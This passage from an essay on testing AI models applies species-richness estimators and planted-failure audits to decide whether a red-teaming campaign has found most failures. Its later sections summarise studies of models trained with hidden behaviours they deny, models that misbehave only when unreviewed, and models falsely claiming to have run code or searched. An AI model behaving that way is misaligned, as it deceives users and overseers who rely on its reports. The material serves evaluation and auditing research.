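The bound can be much weaker for a safety campaign. In the variant of the running example where the pipeline can also find the other 40 failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per test, it can find 70 classes in total. After 500 tests, Chao1 gives about 30.3. The estimate is a valid lower bound, but it would reassure a team that has found 30 classes.

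### When the deduplication rule removes singletons

Singletons are also the entries that a deduplication rule is most likely to remove or create. Some clustering systems drop isolated cases as noise. If a team does this after 100 tests in the running example, the 9.6 expected singletons disappear and 12.9 classes remain. With $f_1 = 0$, the Good-Turing estimate is zero and Chao1 adds nothing, so the list of about 13 classes looks complete. But the pipeline can find 30, and the expected gain from the next test is still about 9.5%.

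False alarms raise the estimates instead. If the judge gives a false alarm in 1% of tests and the rule counts each as a new failure, then after 500 tests the list has about 5 extra entries, all singletons. The Chao1 estimate rises from 30 to about 47. Of the 17 additional classes, 5 are on the list and the other 12 are supposed undiscovered classes that the formula adds because of the false singletons.

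Microbiologists have argued over the same choice. To count the kinds of bacteria in a soil sample, they read many copies of a marker gene and group the sequences. Sequencing machines make random errors, which usually produce sequences that appear only once. drive5's *Singletons*, a page of advice on processing such data, recommends discarding sequences read only once, because most contain at least one error. Elsewhere drive5 warns that Chao1 is then "obviously invalid", because its formula uses the singleton count. Keeping the singletons doesn't solve the problem, because their count is unreliable. By contrast, *Removal of rare amplicon sequence variants from 16S rRNA gene sequence surveys* (Schloss, 2020) argues that removing rare variants biases the interpretation of the data.

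Even software that keeps single reads can have a similar effect. The forum discussion *Reconciling differences in observed features and chao1* explains that the program DADA2 keeps single reads but doesn't infer a variant from one read alone. A sequence that appears once in one sample may appear several times across the whole dataset, so the discussion suggests pooling samples to keep more rare variants. Fierer Lab's *What’s in a Number?* reports that changing one processing setting drastically changed the estimated number of bacterial types.

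A safety team may have ten singletons to check, while the microbiologists had thousands, so someone can read every transcript and remove only the false alarms and repeats. The team can also search earlier campaigns for other instances of each failure.

The counts themselves offer a rough check. Applying the argument behind Chao1 one step further up gives a lower bound on the number of singletons, where $f_3$ is the number of failures seen three times:

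$$f_1 \ge \frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3}$$

After 100 tests in the running example, this gives 8.6, compared with the 9.6 expected. If a list has several doubletons but no singletons, a filter probably removed the singletons. If it has far more singletons than the bound, it may contain many false alarms, but it may also contain many genuinely rare failures.

### Searches that learn

Good-Turing assumes that the next test comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Many red-teaming systems and fuzzers break this assumption by design, because they use earlier findings to choose the next test. The resulting error is called adaptive bias.

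Suppose a search has run 900 tests on recipes, and every failure it has found has appeared several times. Test 901 then finds the first failure on a shared tablet. This is the only singleton, meaning a failure found exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next test finds a new failure is 1/901, or about 0.1%. But the search now moves to variations on the shared tablet, and if 5% of those reveal a new failure, the true chance is about 45 times the estimate.

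Böhme's first evaluation, with the fuzzer AFL on six programs, found reasonably low bias even though the fuzzer learns as it runs. Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns, where the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them further. The estimates are too low because the chance of finding a particular error grows as the search learns. Once the estimate falls to an acceptable level, the campaign may have to run orders of magnitude longer before the true risk falls to that level.

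*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addresses the related problem of predicting how fast a fuzzer will reach new code later in a campaign. The method shuffles the results within stretches of the record short enough that the search changed little. The shuffled record resembles one from a search with a fixed, average distribution, so the usual formulas apply. The method then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the estimated rate against the logarithm of the campaign's length, and extends the line to predict later rates. On four of five programs, the prediction error was at most a tenth of that of a standard ecological method.

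Liyanage and colleagues also point out that adaptive bias can make the estimate too high or too low. If a search narrows as it learns, as Tava's attack-writing model did, many singletons may come from early rounds that it would no longer repeat. The estimate is then too high for the next test.

A safety team that already reserves a fixed share of tests for random sampling can avoid much of this difficulty by calculating $f_1/n$ from those tests alone. The estimate applies only to the random part of the campaign and is less precise because $n$ is smaller.

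Another proposal is to wait until $f_1$ falls to $f_2$. If all failures are equally likely, this happens when each has appeared about twice on average, and from then on there are at least as many singletons as undiscovered failures. Some researchers think that little remains to be learned by that stage, so adaptive bias is small. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) is a plan to test this idea, with no results yet. The study will compare estimates from the same fuzzer with and without feedback, and check twelve estimators on generated programs with a known amount of reachable code.

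The running example shows how the rule can fail even without adaptive bias. After 200 tests, the pipeline has about 5 singletons and 6 doubletons, so it has passed the crossing point. The variant with 40 very rare failures has almost the same counts as the original, but about 42 failures remain undiscovered. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that the crossing may never occur for some programs, and they treat the rarity of such cases as an assumption to test.

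### Too high for the next test, too low for the total

Fuzzing studies report estimation errors that seem to contradict each other. Lee and Böhme (2025) find in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that Good-Turing greatly overstates the risk remaining after testing. Attanayake and colleagues cite evaluations in which estimates of the total reachable code were systematically too low.

Lee and Böhme distinguish three quantities. Residual risk is the probability that the next test triggers an undiscovered bug. Discovery probability is the probability that the next test reaches any new code, whether or not that code has a bug. Coverage rate is the expected number of new pieces of code that the next test reaches. Residual risk can't exceed discovery probability, which can't exceed coverage rate. Good-Turing estimates coverage rate, the largest of the three.

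The gap is wide when one test can reveal many things at once. In the paper's worked example, an imaginary program has a rarely used branch containing about 1,000 pieces of code. After 99 runs, four pieces are singletons. Run 100 enters the branch for the first time and raises the number of singletons to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate is then 1,021/100 = 10.21, which is impossible for a probability.

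Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton, using an estimator Ma and Chao devised for Chinese poems, in which many characters occur together. Only three of the 100 runs contain a singleton, so the estimate is 0.03. This method is closer to the earlier argument about setting one test aside, because a test with 1,000 singletons is still only one test that would have revealed something new.

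On eight real programs with feedback switched off, the new estimate's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's according to the paper's summary, or a quarter according to its results section. The benefit varied widely between programs. For the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes of fuzzing. The new estimate reached that level after 7 minutes, while Good-Turing took nearly 6 hours. For the image library libpng, the two methods had almost the same average error.

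Both estimates were much too high as measures of the chance of finding a bug, since most new code contains none. On four programs with known bugs, Good-Turing's average relative error ranged from 124 to 3,557 times the true risk, and the new estimator's from 39 to 348 times. By these figures, the new estimator's error was 3 to 20 times smaller, though the paper describes the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude.

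With feedback on, the results depended on how the estimator handled adaptive bias. One method counts singletons only since the search last changed, and its estimates were too low by a factor of more than 100 on every program. Another makes a separate estimate for each starting input and averages them. Its results were typically about 70 times too high, or about 30 times too high with the new way of counting.

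A single test can also reveal several failures. Suppose the last of 500 tests is the first to use a shared tablet, and the assistant discloses a medical appointment, an address, a prescription, a debt and a surprise party to the wrong person. If the rule counts these as five failures and there are no other singletons, $f_1/n$ is 1%, and the share of tests containing a singleton is 0.2%. The 1% estimates the slope of the discovery curve, but the 0.2% is more useful for judging whether another test is likely to reveal any new failure.

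An estimate of the expected gain from the next test can therefore be too high while an estimate of the total number of failures is too low. The 40 failures that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a test add only 0.04 percentage points to the expected gain from the next test, but they add 40 to the total.

### What researchers have counted in language models

Research on language models has begun to use similar estimators, though the examples here count knowledge or meanings instead of safety failures. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model could name. They sent the same request for 20 theorems 30,000 times, checked the answers against reference sites such as Wikipedia, and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. They then used a smoothed version of Good-Turing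 to predict how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many queries.

OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 produced more theorems than GPT-4o (868 compared with 702), but had a lower estimated total (1,064 compared with 1,189). Li and colleagues write that models typically reveal 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but in the paper's main results the share ranges from 19% to 100% and is above half in most cases.

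The estimate that Li and colleagues describe as total knowledge measures only what a model would eventually say in reply to one kind of request. They put the total at 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. It is hard to believe that the small model knows more than six times as many theorems, and more likely that its answers were more varied. For another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the estimator found no diseases beyond the 763 the model had already named, though the reference list has 11,872. That may be a false plateau like those a persona generator produces, since a different prompt might well bring out more.

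*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) looks at very small samples, where one singleton more or less can change the estimate considerably. In its worked example, a language model's 15 answers to one question had six different meanings, three of which appeared once, so Good-Turing gives 3/15 = 0.200. The paper's correction moves the estimate towards 0.5, and does so more strongly when singletons make up more of the sample. Here it gives 0.204, slightly closer to the assumed true value of 0.210.

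One example with an assumed answer is weak evidence, and the paper's 360 experiments used artificial distributions and word counts from Shakespeare and Google, not language model replies. The method also doesn't help a safety team that has no singletons (failures seen exactly once), because the Good-Turing estimate is then zero and the method's adjustment leaves it at zero.

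## Tests that tell an exhausted space from an exhausted method

To tell whether a plateau is real, testers need information that the flat curve doesn't contain. They can change one part of the pipeline, compare the failures that two generators find, plant failures in the assistant, or check the list of failures against real use. Running the same pipeline for longer or fitting a better formula to its results cannot show whether the plateau is real.

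### Changing one part of the pipeline

Before changing anything, the team writes down how many new failures the old pipeline should find in the next batch of tests. Böhme gives a formula for this forecast. If a campaign of $n$ tests has $f_1$ singletons, and Chao1 estimates that $\hat{f}_0$ failures remain undiscovered, the estimated chance that a test reveals any particular one of them is

$$q = \frac{f_1}{f_1+n\hat{f}_0}$$

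The expected number of new failures in the next $m$ tests is then $\hat{f}_0$ times $1-(1-q)^m$.

After 500 tests in the running example, the forecast from the expected counts is 0.06 new classes in the next 100 tests. For an actual campaign with one singleton and one doubleton, it would be 0.16. The team then replaces the persona generator, keeps the template, assistant, judge and deduplication rule unchanged, and runs 100 tests.

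Suppose the new generator reaches the 40 failures that the old one missed, and the judge can flag 30 of them. If each of those 30 has a 1% chance of appearing per test and counts as its own class, the 100 tests should reveal $30(1-0.99^{100}) \approx 19$ new failures. Ten tests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the new generator could reach only three more failures, the team would need about 100 tests for the same chance.

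If the plateau is real, the new generator should find almost nothing new. But it can also find little because the two generators produce similar users, so the team should first check that the new inputs differ. Even if they do, finding nothing new in 100 tests is compatible with up to 3% of such tests revealing a new failure. Finding nothing new in 500 tests lowers that limit to 0.6%.

New entries can also mislead. An unfamiliar style of conversation may set off false alarms, and even one false alarm counted as a new failure would be many times the forecast, so someone has to read the new cases. The generator may also write users who would never exist, and their failures may lie outside the space of interest.

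It helps to run another 100 tests with the old pipeline at the same time. If those also find several new failures, the assistant has probably changed since the first campaign, or the forecast was wrong.

Changing several parts at once can show that a plateau is false, but not why. Suppose the team also has a better judge that flags every failure it is given. The table shows how many classes each combination could eventually add to the old list of 30.

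| | Old judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator only | 0 | 15 |
| Old and new generators | 30 | 55 |

A team that tried only the combination in the bottom right corner would find 55 more classes without knowing which change was responsible. It might credit the new judge and go back to the old generator for the next version of the assistant.

Strict one-at-a-time testing can also miss failures. The two changes add 15 and 30 classes when made separately, or 45 in total, but 55 when made together. The extra ten are failures that only the new generator reaches and only the better judge flags. The team can find them by testing all four combinations of generator and judge, which takes little extra work because both judges can score the same stored transcripts.

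### A generator that levelled off early

In compiler testing, changing the generator exposed a false plateau. *FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) compares two systems that use the same language model and sampling settings to write programs that might crash a compiler. The older system, Fuzz4All, starts from a single prompt based on the compiler's documentation. FunFuzz runs five searches in parallel, starts each on a different topic and favours programs that reach new parts of the compiler. The searches exchange promising programs every three hours.

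In three 24-hour runs on the C compiler GCC, Fuzz4All found 5 distinct failures and levelled off early, while FunFuzz found 14 and kept finding new ones throughout. Both counts use the same deduplication rule. Fuzz4All therefore missed at least nine failures in GCC, and its plateau was false.

A third system, Kitten, makes small changes to a collection of existing test programs. It found 9 failures in GCC, although it processes more than three times as many programs a day as FunFuzz.

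On GCC, five separate copies of Fuzz4All covered 12% less of the compiler's code than a single copy, even though they ran slightly more programs in total. Each copy had time to run only about a fifth of the programs, so the copies probably repeated one another's early steps. On the C++ version of GCC, five copies covered more code than one, but they also ran over twice as many programs.

FunFuzz's own total of 14 failures in GCC was far from complete. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues started it from Kitten's collection of programs, it found 34. It also ran nearly twice as many programs, so the new starting point may not account for the whole gain.

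The counts are small, and the researchers built FunFuzz, the winning system. On another compiler, Clang, Kitten found 26 failures and FunFuzz found 24. But false alarms are unlikely to explain the results, because compiler developers confirmed 80 of the 119 failures that FunFuzz found across its configurations, and another 9 matched known problems.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also switched on features one at a time. Rewarding programs that failed to compile increased the code covered in the C++ version of GCC by about 8,000 lines but reduced it in the C version by about 32,000. Likewise, a change that helps with one AI assistant may not help with another.

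### Comparing the finds of two generators

The overlap between two lists of failures can give a rough estimate of the total. The team runs generators A and B separately, with everything else the same, and counts the failures each one finds and the failures both find. Suppose A finds 30, B finds 28, and 24 are on both lists.

Since 24 of B's 28 finds are also on A's list, A seems to catch about 86% of all failures. If its 30 finds are 86% of the total, the total is

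$$\hat{N} = \frac{30 \times 28}{24} = 35$$

The combined list has 34 failures, so about one seems to be missing. Ecologists call this capture-recapture calculation the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that researchers have also used capture-recapture to estimate the number of faults in large codebases.

If the plateau is real, the two lists should be nearly the same, and the estimate should be close to the length of the combined list. If the plateau is false and the generators work independently, each should find many failures that the other misses. For an assistant with 100 failures, two independent lists of 30 and 28 failures would share only about 8.

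The estimate is too low when the same failures are easy for both generators. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the chances that A and B find failure $i$ during their campaigns, and let a bar stand for the average over all $N$ failures. Using expected counts, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = N \times \frac{\bar{a}\,\bar{b}}{\overline{ab}}$$

If $a_i$ and $b_i$ tend to be high for the same failures, the average of their products is larger than the product of their averages, so the estimate is less than $N$.

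For example, the assistant might have 100 failures, of which both generators can reach only the same 35. If A finds each reachable failure with probability 30/35 and B with probability 28/35, the expected counts are again 30, 28 and 24, so the estimate is still 35. It also looks precise, because the usual formula gives a standard error of only about 1.2.

Generators built on language models are likely to have this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guessing would produce 33% agreement. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on more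 than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, particularly among models trained to follow instructions. Exam mistakes are only indirect evidence about the users a model would write, but Kim and colleagues also cite research on creative tasks, in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

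Testers can reduce the shared gaps by basing the generators on different sources. One generator might use a language model, while the other uses real conversations or personas written by people who work with the relevant users. A large overlap between these generators would be much better evidence of true saturation than a large overlap between two that both use language models.

Using more than two generators allows more realistic calculations. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of capture-recapture in which bugs differ in how easy they are to find and testers differ in skill. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that software inspections need at least four inspectors for suitable estimates. None of these versions can count failures that no generator can reach.

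Generators that specialise in different users cause the opposite error. In the running example, the old generator finds 30 classes and the new one finds 19 others. There is no overlap, so the formula divides by zero. A common correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives $31 \times 20 / 1 - 1 = 619$, although the two generators can find only 60 classes between them with the old judge. A small overlap therefore shows that the lists are incomplete, but the total estimated from it can be far too high.

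### Shared gaps in HoF-Bench

Researchers can measure shared gaps directly when they already have a list of real failures. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 published security vulnerabilities that their company's AI-based analyser had found in eight software projects. Each model analysed the vulnerable files in four separate passes without being told what was wrong, and an automated judge credited only reports that identified the published flaw.

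Four passes by the best model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities, while one pass by each of the four leading models found an expected 68. The gain is small, and the researchers called the comparison exploratory. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for \$66, compared with \$128 for the best model's four passes.

On average, a model's single pass found only 68% of what the same model found in four, and much of that gap was due to chance. A team that compares two generators after one short run each could easily mistake such variation for a difference in what the generators can find.

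All ten models missed the same 11 vulnerabilities in every pass, even with a short security briefing on the code. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all ten would have been only about 0.03, given each model's success rate. A capture-recapture estimate that assumed independence would have put the total at about 84, the number the models found together, when the true number was at least 95.

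Nine of the 11 were in code written in C, which suggests that the models shared a particular weakness. The models also had the same instructions and filtering process, which may have made their misses more alike. Because an AI system discovered all 95 vulnerabilities, the list leaves out any that such systems cannot find.

Simecek and colleagues also measured the effect of the filter that removes weak reports. They had stored every review, so they could recompute the results with one review per report instead of three reviews and a final decision, without running any model's code search again. Across all the models and both versions of the test, the number of successful matches changed from 1,007 to 974, so the filter had little effect on the totals.

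Company employees built the benchmark, and nobody checked the automated judge's decisions by hand, so a difference of three vulnerabilities is weak evidence. The 11 shared misses are harder to dismiss, because independence predicts only 0.03.

### Planting known failures

A team can also measure what fraction of known failures the whole pipeline finds. An engineer might alter a copy of the assistant so that it drops one type of allergy from its memory, or train the copy to reveal appointments on shared devices. The people running the pipeline should not know which failures the engineer planted. Alternatively, the team can restore an old version of the assistant, whose failures are known from past incidents, and run the pipeline on that.

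Suppose the engineer in the running example plants 20 failures that resemble the natural ones. The tests should trigger about 12 of them, the judge should flag 9, and 6, or 30%, should appear as separate classes. If the pipeline recovers natural failures at the same rate, the 30 classes on the list imply a total of $30/0.3 = 100$.

With only 20 planted failures, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from 12% to 54%, which puts the total between 55 and about 250. Even the low end is well above 30. If the plateau is real, the pipeline should recover nearly all the planted failures, and recovering 20 out of 20 would put the upper limit on the total at about 35.

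Planted failures also show where the pipeline goes wrong, because the team knows what to look for in the logs. In this example, 8 failures never occurred, 3 occurred in transcripts that the judge passed, and 3 were grouped into other classes.

The main difficulty is that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Leek, 2022) describes an experiment that ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of computing time. The fuzzers found none of the 50 natural bugs, and the artificial bugs were significantly easier to find. If a safety pipeline found 90% of planted failures but only 30 of 100 natural ones, the estimated total of natural failures would be 33. The people who choose the planted failures may also overlook the same situations as the people who wrote the persona generator.

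Researchers usually plant a failure in a language model by training it to behave badly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

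With ordinary chat alone, the investigator correctly guessed the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which another model wrote varied text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%, which still left the behaviour unidentified in 42% of runs.

One of the behaviours was that the model gave researchers from the AI company Anthropic only positive feedback, while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. A different tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, and some of those users said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A persona generator that never produced an Anthropic researcher would have had the same blind spot as ordinary chat.

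How the researchers planted a behaviour greatly affected the results. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that using only one training method can create false confidence, and that deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

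These success rates don't transfer directly to a discovery curve, because naming a hidden behaviour in ten guesses is a different task from flagging a failing conversation. A team has to measure how many planted failures its own pipeline recovers, preferably with failures planted in several ways.

A test that plants failures also has to check that each one works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used only seven AuditBench models, selected for how clearly they showed their hidden behaviour. If a planted failure never occurs even when an engineer supplies its trigger, the pipeline cannot find it, and counting it as a miss would make the recovery rate too low.

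### Two models that pass the same tests

In another experiment, Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their replies. They also trained five comparison models without the hidden behaviour. Ten methods of provoking the behaviour, each with 100 replies per model, produced it equally often in both groups. A tester using those methods could not have told which models had a hidden behaviour left to find.

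Further training did separate the models with the hidden behaviour from the comparison models. Kane and colleagues trained both groups on obvious examples of the misbehaviour but allowed only 5% of the parameters to change. The models with the hidden behaviour learned to show it more strongly.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot. Training only 5% of the adjustable parameters on examples of this behaviour had 64% of the effect of training all of them. The same limited training had no effect when the examples showed angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in this model.

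A safety team could use this method to investigate a suspected failure without knowing what triggers it. The team would need permission to retrain the assistant, suitable comparisons, and examples of the failure. Because it requires examples, the method would not help with kinds of failure that nobody has imagined. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

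### Comparing the list with real use

A team can test the forecast more directly against failures that users or outside testers encounter. Before a limited release, the team records the forecast and a list of known failures. It then takes a random sample of real sessions, with users' permission, and asks reviewers to look for failures not on the list.

If each of the 40 unreached failures again occurs in one in 1,000 real sessions, reviewers who read 75 random sessions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If they read 500, they would find about 16 different ones on average. If the plateau is real and covers the situations in which people use the assistant, they should find no new failures.

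Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI made a forecast of this kind in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took anonymised ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, kept each one up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred.

The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at how often it misbehaved in real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across this model and two earlier ones, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was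 35.2.

A high correlation doesn't mean that every forecast was useful. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better for most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. After release, their automated audit found none. This is close to a test of saturation, but the audit may have missed the same kinds of misbehaviour before and after release. A field comparison is more convincing if people, or at least a different judge, examine the real sessions.

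They looked for the source of their errors by changing one part at a time. First they had GPT-5.4 reply again to its own real conversations in the test environment, so any difference from its real rate had to come mainly from the environment. Then they kept the model and environment fixed and substituted conversations from the older model. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without the environment's effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

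Outside researchers can try a weaker version with public data. When Williams and colleagues used conversations collected in 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Neither source is likely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

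Complaints from users are a poor substitute for a random sample. A bug report does not show how many users encountered the bug, as *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out. The paper applies the singleton estimate to user encounters instead of tests, so the result concerns the next user, but it tests the method only on artificial populations. For the assistant with memory, complaints would miss many privacy failures because the person whose appointment the assistant reveals may never find out.

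A quiet first month may also mean the early users were all similar, or that outside testers made little effort. The team should therefore record how many sessions reviewers read and how many hours testers worked. New failures can also mislead if the assistant changed after the campaign, so reviewers should try to reproduce each one on the version the team tested.

### Starting with the cheapest tests

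A reasonable order puts the work on existing data first and leaves anything that exposes users until last.

1. Use the stored transcripts. The team can redraw the curve at other deduplication thresholds, read a sample of the conversations that the judge passed, and check whether the simulated users stopped varying.
2. Run transcripts of known failures through the judge and the deduplication rule. This tests only those two parts, but it needs no new conversations.
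3. Replace the generator for about 100 tests, then restore it and change the template. The generator runs also supply the lists for capture-recapture.
4. Plant failures and run the whole pipeline. This requires engineering work and another campaign.
5. Compare the list with sessions from a limited release, or with the results of outside testers.

The team should keep investigating after it finds one fault. In the running example, a better judge raises the plateau from 30 classes to 45, and separating the merged failures raises it to 60. Both new plateaus are still false, because the team cannot find 40 failures until it changes the generator.

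| Results | Likely cause of the plateau |
|---|---|
| A stricter threshold adds classes, and reviewers agree that they are different failures | The deduplication rule merges failures |
| Reviewers find failures among the conversations that the judge passed | The judge has a blind spot |
| A new generator adds failures, but a new template does not | The old generator writes too narrow a range of users |
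| A new template adds failures, but a new generator does not | The old template excludes some situations |
| Two changes add failures only when the team makes both | Each part blocks the same failures |
| Two generators find nearly the same failures, but the pipeline misses working planted ones | The generators share a gap, or a later part of the pipeline loses failures |
| The pipeline recovers the planted failures, but users meet unlisted ones | The planted failures were too easy, or the tests do not resemble real use |
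| Every change adds entries, but reviewers reject most of them | The plateau may be real, and the judge is raising false alarms |
| No change adds failures, the pipeline recovers the planted ones, and real use reveals nothing new | The plateau is probably real |

The last row shows the results a team should expect for the other assistant in the running example, the one with only 30 failures. A different generator finds the same 30, so the overlap estimate is also 30. The pipeline recovers all 20 planted failures, and reviewers find nothing new in the real sessions.

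This agreement should reassure the team less if the tests could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the team initially thinks the plateau is equally likely to be real or false. If each of the four tests has a 30% chance of missing a false plateau, and their errors are independent, the chance that the plateau is false falls to about 0.8% once all four indicate that it is real.

But if there is also a 10% chance that a false plateau comes from a gap that all four tests share, the final figure is nearly 10%. Such a gap could exist if nobody thought of shared tablets when writing the personas, choosing the planted failures or selecting the early users. Repeating the same tests would hardly reduce that risk, so people who did not design the pipeline, such as families who share a device, should try the assistant next.
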